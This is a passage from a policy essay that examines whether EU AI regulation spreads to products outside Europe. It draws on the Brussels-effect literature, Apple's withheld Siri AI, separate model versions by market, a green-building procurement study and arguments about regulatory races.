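Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expanded these conditions and applied them to the proposed AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They added, for instance, that the effect is more likely when a few multinational companies dominate an industry, and when buyers outside Europe see compliance with European rules as a sign of quality.

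In their account, a company first decides whether the European market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for other customers. The rules change products outside Europe only if the company stays and sells the compliant version there too. An American company that complies only for its European customers is just part of the covered segment. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, likewise distinguishes a law's reach beyond the EU from voluntary adoption.

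For AI, the second decision depends largely on how early in development the required change comes. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change to the training data an early fork and a change to the user interface a late one. In an example with invented figures, a developer earns €700 million a year outside the EU. The table shows how much of this revenue the developer would have to lose by selling the compliant version there before a second version paid for itself.

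| What differs in the second version | Yearly cost of keeping it | Loss of outside revenue that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's standing instructions | €0.5 million | 0.07% |
| Fine-tuning | €5 million | 0.7% |
| The whole base model | €100 million | 14% |

If selling the compliant version everywhere would lose the developer 5 percent of its outside revenue, or €35 million, it would keep a second version that needed only new instructions or fine-tuning. It would sell the compliant version everywhere if a second version required training another base model. These costs don't depend on the number of customers, so as outside revenue grows, a smaller percentage loss is enough to justify a second version, unless training costs grow just as fast.

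### How the 2022 predictions have fared

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act. The table compares some of their predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Makers of some high-risk systems, such as medical devices, will comply worldwide | Untested, because the EU postponed these duties |
| Makers of general-purpose models may comply worldwide if the rules require changes to the model itself | Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice, but it is unclear how much they changed |
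| Much of the Digital Markets Act will have little effect on products outside the EU | Apple withheld an AI assistant from European iPhones and launched it elsewhere |
| Other governments will copy parts of the AI Act | Few have |

The first prediction is the most important for safety, and the reasoning behind it is sound. A medical device company usually sells one design in Europe and the United States because repeating the clinical studies for a second would be very expensive. But high-risk systems were expected to make up only 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and companies already build some of them, such as credit scoring systems, separately for each country.

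Articles arguing that the Brussels effect is reviving, such as The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, cite a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies that mention the AI Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But only 13 percent of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those mentioned the Act, so that 47 percent amounts to about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample.

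Hajdari also writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But the Act applies to those that sell AI in the EU, and many of the American companies have a large European business. A disclosure also doesn't show which version of a product a customer in Texas gets.

Privacy law has had a clearer influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use the terms of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for only a few months, so its influence may grow.

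### What the code of practice changed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test because it covers the models themselves. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic among the companies that signed it. If a signatory tests a model before selling it in Europe and sells the same model in the United States, its American customers also get a tested model.

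Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if the company finds a fault in its European product through those tests, an American court could conclude that it knew about the same fault in its American version, which gives it a reason to fix both. They add, more speculatively, that the same worry could lead a company to keep its versions separate, so that a fault in one would not count as evidence about the other.

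But the signatories may have been following much of the code already. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from an Oxford research group, found that for most of the safety measures it examined, the documents of at least five companies contained relevant statements. A company that applies such a measure worldwide may be continuing what it did before. To attribute a practice to the code, a researcher would have to show that signatories adopted it after signing and that Meta, which refused to sign, did not. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because Meta still has to comply with the AI Act.

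### Products that Europeans did not get

In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU when it launched later that year, though it would be available there on Macs. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The law covers Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software.

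A European Commission spokesman replied that the decision was Apple's alone because nothing in the law stops it from introducing new products, Newsday reported. Apple had offered a European version that limited the data assistants could use, but the Commission did not accept it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026). When the assistant launched in September, it was available in Britain but missing from iPhones in the EU and China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

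Bradford's first condition is therefore weaker protection than it seems. Europe is too large for Apple to abandon, yet Apple could still withhold one product on some of its devices. Companies can withhold products one at a time without changing the versions they sell elsewhere. However, the dispute was about rivals' access to the iPhone, not how the assistant behaves. Apple has a strong commercial reason to resist opening its phones to competitors, and it might put up less resistance to a rule on warnings about doubtful answers.

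Other companies have also held products back. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that developers delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. If so, the other 89 percent reached Europe without such a delay, though the figure doesn't show whether the European versions behave like the American ones.

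### How cheaply a model can behave differently

Separate versions are harder to notice than missing products. Tesla once used a software update to cut back its driver assistance system in Europe after the rules there changed, and left its cars elsewhere as they were. A company can also make different changes for different groups of users. After Italy's 2023 block, OpenAI added an age check for new users in Italy, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a setting that let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. Only the setting could count as a change outside the market the rules cover, and OpenAI denied that the block was the reason for it.

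Governments get their own versions too. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. One advantage of a separate version is that it can keep a government buyer's demand for fewer refusals from changing the model everyone else uses.

Changing a model's behaviour is cheap compared with training it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the accurate and careless agents differed only in their prompts, and removing a model's refusals also costs little. A developer can therefore vary warnings, refusals and tone between markets. If customers outside a rule dislike a trait that the rule rewards, the developer will probably offer them a version without it. If they don't mind the trait, the developer has no reason to pay even a small amount for a second version, and the trait will spread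 to their market.

Some drawbacks of separate versions apply wherever the two versions split. The developer has to test both after every update, and customers may object to a double standard, as they did when Nestlé sold more hazardous products in some poorer countries. Telling customers apart is less of a problem. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a company could usually do so by a user's internet address.

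Changes to training data are more likely to spread. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of the training data for its European model would have to train a second base model to offer that knowledge elsewhere. A regulator that wants to influence products abroad could therefore aim its rules at training data. But it would have to avoid requiring local data, because if a model for Europe had to learn mainly from European data, developers would need a separate model for Europe anyway.

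Open-weight models are a special case because their developers can't control which version people download. A developer that publishes a single version has to either make it comply with EU rules for everyone or exclude Europeans. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld the right to use the models from people and companies based in the EU. Such a licence may deter a large European company, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading a copy.

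### Green buildings and the people who design them

A government purchasing rule can help private buyers even if they never get the government's version of a product, because it can create suppliers that private buyers also use. In the closest test of this, *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard but did not require this of private developers. Most of the policies specified LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as efficient use of water and energy.

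The study covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with green building policies were already larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the policies' effect. Simcoe and Toffel instead compared them with cities of similar size where a similar share of vehicles were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a measure of environmental preferences. They made a second comparison for cities that had no policy but bordered one that did. Officials in those cities had no policy that might lead them to favour green projects when issuing permits, so this comparison helps rule out such favouritism as an explanation.

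| | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities studied, and comparison cities | 26 and 180 | 80 and 291 |
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year of the policy | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (about 12%) |
| Extra building professionals accredited in LEED, per year of the policy | 9.2 (about 22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |
| Faster growth after the policy than before it | Yes, but possibly by chance | Yes |

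The evidence in the last row is the weakest. A stricter analysis compared growth before and after adoption, and its results for the 26 cities with a policy were positive but not statistically significant. The results for the neighbours were significant, but their architects and contractors were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the comparison cities before the policies began. They may have been preparing for policies under public discussion.

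Simcoe and Toffel think the effect spread through suppliers. Architects were reluctant to learn the standard before clients asked for it, and developers were reluctant to ask for it while few architects knew it. Public buildings could break this deadlock by offering guaranteed work. To test this, they looked at policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, assuming these cities were too far away to influence a local developer directly but close enough to share architects. They estimate that multiplying the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles by about 2.7 added 0.56 private registrations per city by 2008, and that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

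The data gave less support to other explanations. If the policies had mainly made people aware of the standard, they should have worked best in cities with greener residents, but they did not. If they had mainly lowered suppliers' prices, they should have worked best in small cities with little competition, which they did not do either.

In AI, the equivalent suppliers would be auditors, test developers and engineers who know how to make a model state its confidence accurately. A ministry's contracts could pay for the first good test of that accuracy, and a bank could then use the same test to choose a model. This could work even where GSA's clause reserves a custom model for the government, because the clause doesn't stop an auditor from working for a bank.

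It would probably work less well for AI than in construction. Simcoe and Toffel caution that government is an unusually large customer in construction, accounting for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair. LEED was also becoming the dominant standard just as the cities acted, and private owners could profit from it because certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent higher rents. A bank might similarly pay for a model that indicates when its answers are uncertain, but most users of companion apps probably wouldn't. And the ideological neutrality that OMB memo M-26-04 requires has no accepted equivalent of LEED.

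The study also counted registered buildings and did not measure how much energy they saved. An AI certificate could likewise become popular without making models much safer. Simcoe and Toffel add that a sharp pass mark can lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better.

### Will each country have its own AI?

Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to take different approaches to AI. Their paper *AI regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies comply, evade it or leave the market, and the government then decides whether to step up enforcement. When many governments play this game at once, they may adopt different national rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One government's rules may also become the world standard, as in the Brussels effect. Or national rules may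 diverge so much that companies have to make a different product for each country.

They think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments see AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy, and will accept higher costs to keep control. They point to China's restrictions on training data and foreign AI, and to the Trump administration's turn towards deregulation in January 2025. They expect governments to keep their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and to cooperate mainly with allies. Legislation so far supports their view. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few governments had copied the AI Act, with Canada and Brazil coming closest.

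The argument is stronger for laws than for products. Countries can have different laws while a company sells the same model in all of them, as long as the model satisfies the strictest law. Siegmann and Anderljung treat the Brussels effect as a matter of degree, so a safety test that developers applied worldwide would count even if the United States never adopted a European law. But one model can't satisfy rules that directly conflict. If European law required a model to refuse some requests and an American government contract required it to answer them, the developer would have to make two versions or give up a customer.

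Fragmentation would not support the strong claim either. A rule would still improve the version sold where it applied, as in the formal model with separate product lines. Fragmentation prevents most of the improvement from spreading beyond that market, but it doesn't cause leakage.

Lancieri and colleagues are more worried about a different kind of uniformity, in which companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt weak rules.

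### Warnings about rivals as a reason not to regulate

One argument for weak rules is that strict ones will let others take the lead in AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the most common version, that regulation will let China win. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight now in the hope of gaining a technological lead.

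Abiri shows how widely politicians and companies argue that regulating AI would help foreign rivals. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race without it. OpenAI told the US government that state laws could undermine national security. In 2023, China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

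According to Abiri, the policy makes sense only if three things are true. First, the lead has to last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Second, rules have to slow innovation considerably, but he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Third, moving faster has to make a country safer, but he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and biological weapons harder to prevent.

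Abiri makes a good case against giving up safety rules in general, but a company's warning about leakage can be self-serving and still be correct. The state laws on pornography sites, for example, did cause substantial leakage. Legislators can't dismiss the risk just because lobbyists exaggerate it. Abiri's evidence that rivals catch up quickly also complicates the case for regulation. If a lead lasts only months, a rule that keeps a dangerous capability off the market in one country may delay its spread by only months, unless other countries adopt similar rules.

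Leakage, in which a restricted activity moves elsewhere, is also a separate issue from the race with China to build the most capable models. Legislators can ask opponents of a rule which activity they expect to move, how much, and where. For a rule on companion apps, the relevant competitors are the other apps in the same store, regardless of which country has the best AI laboratory.
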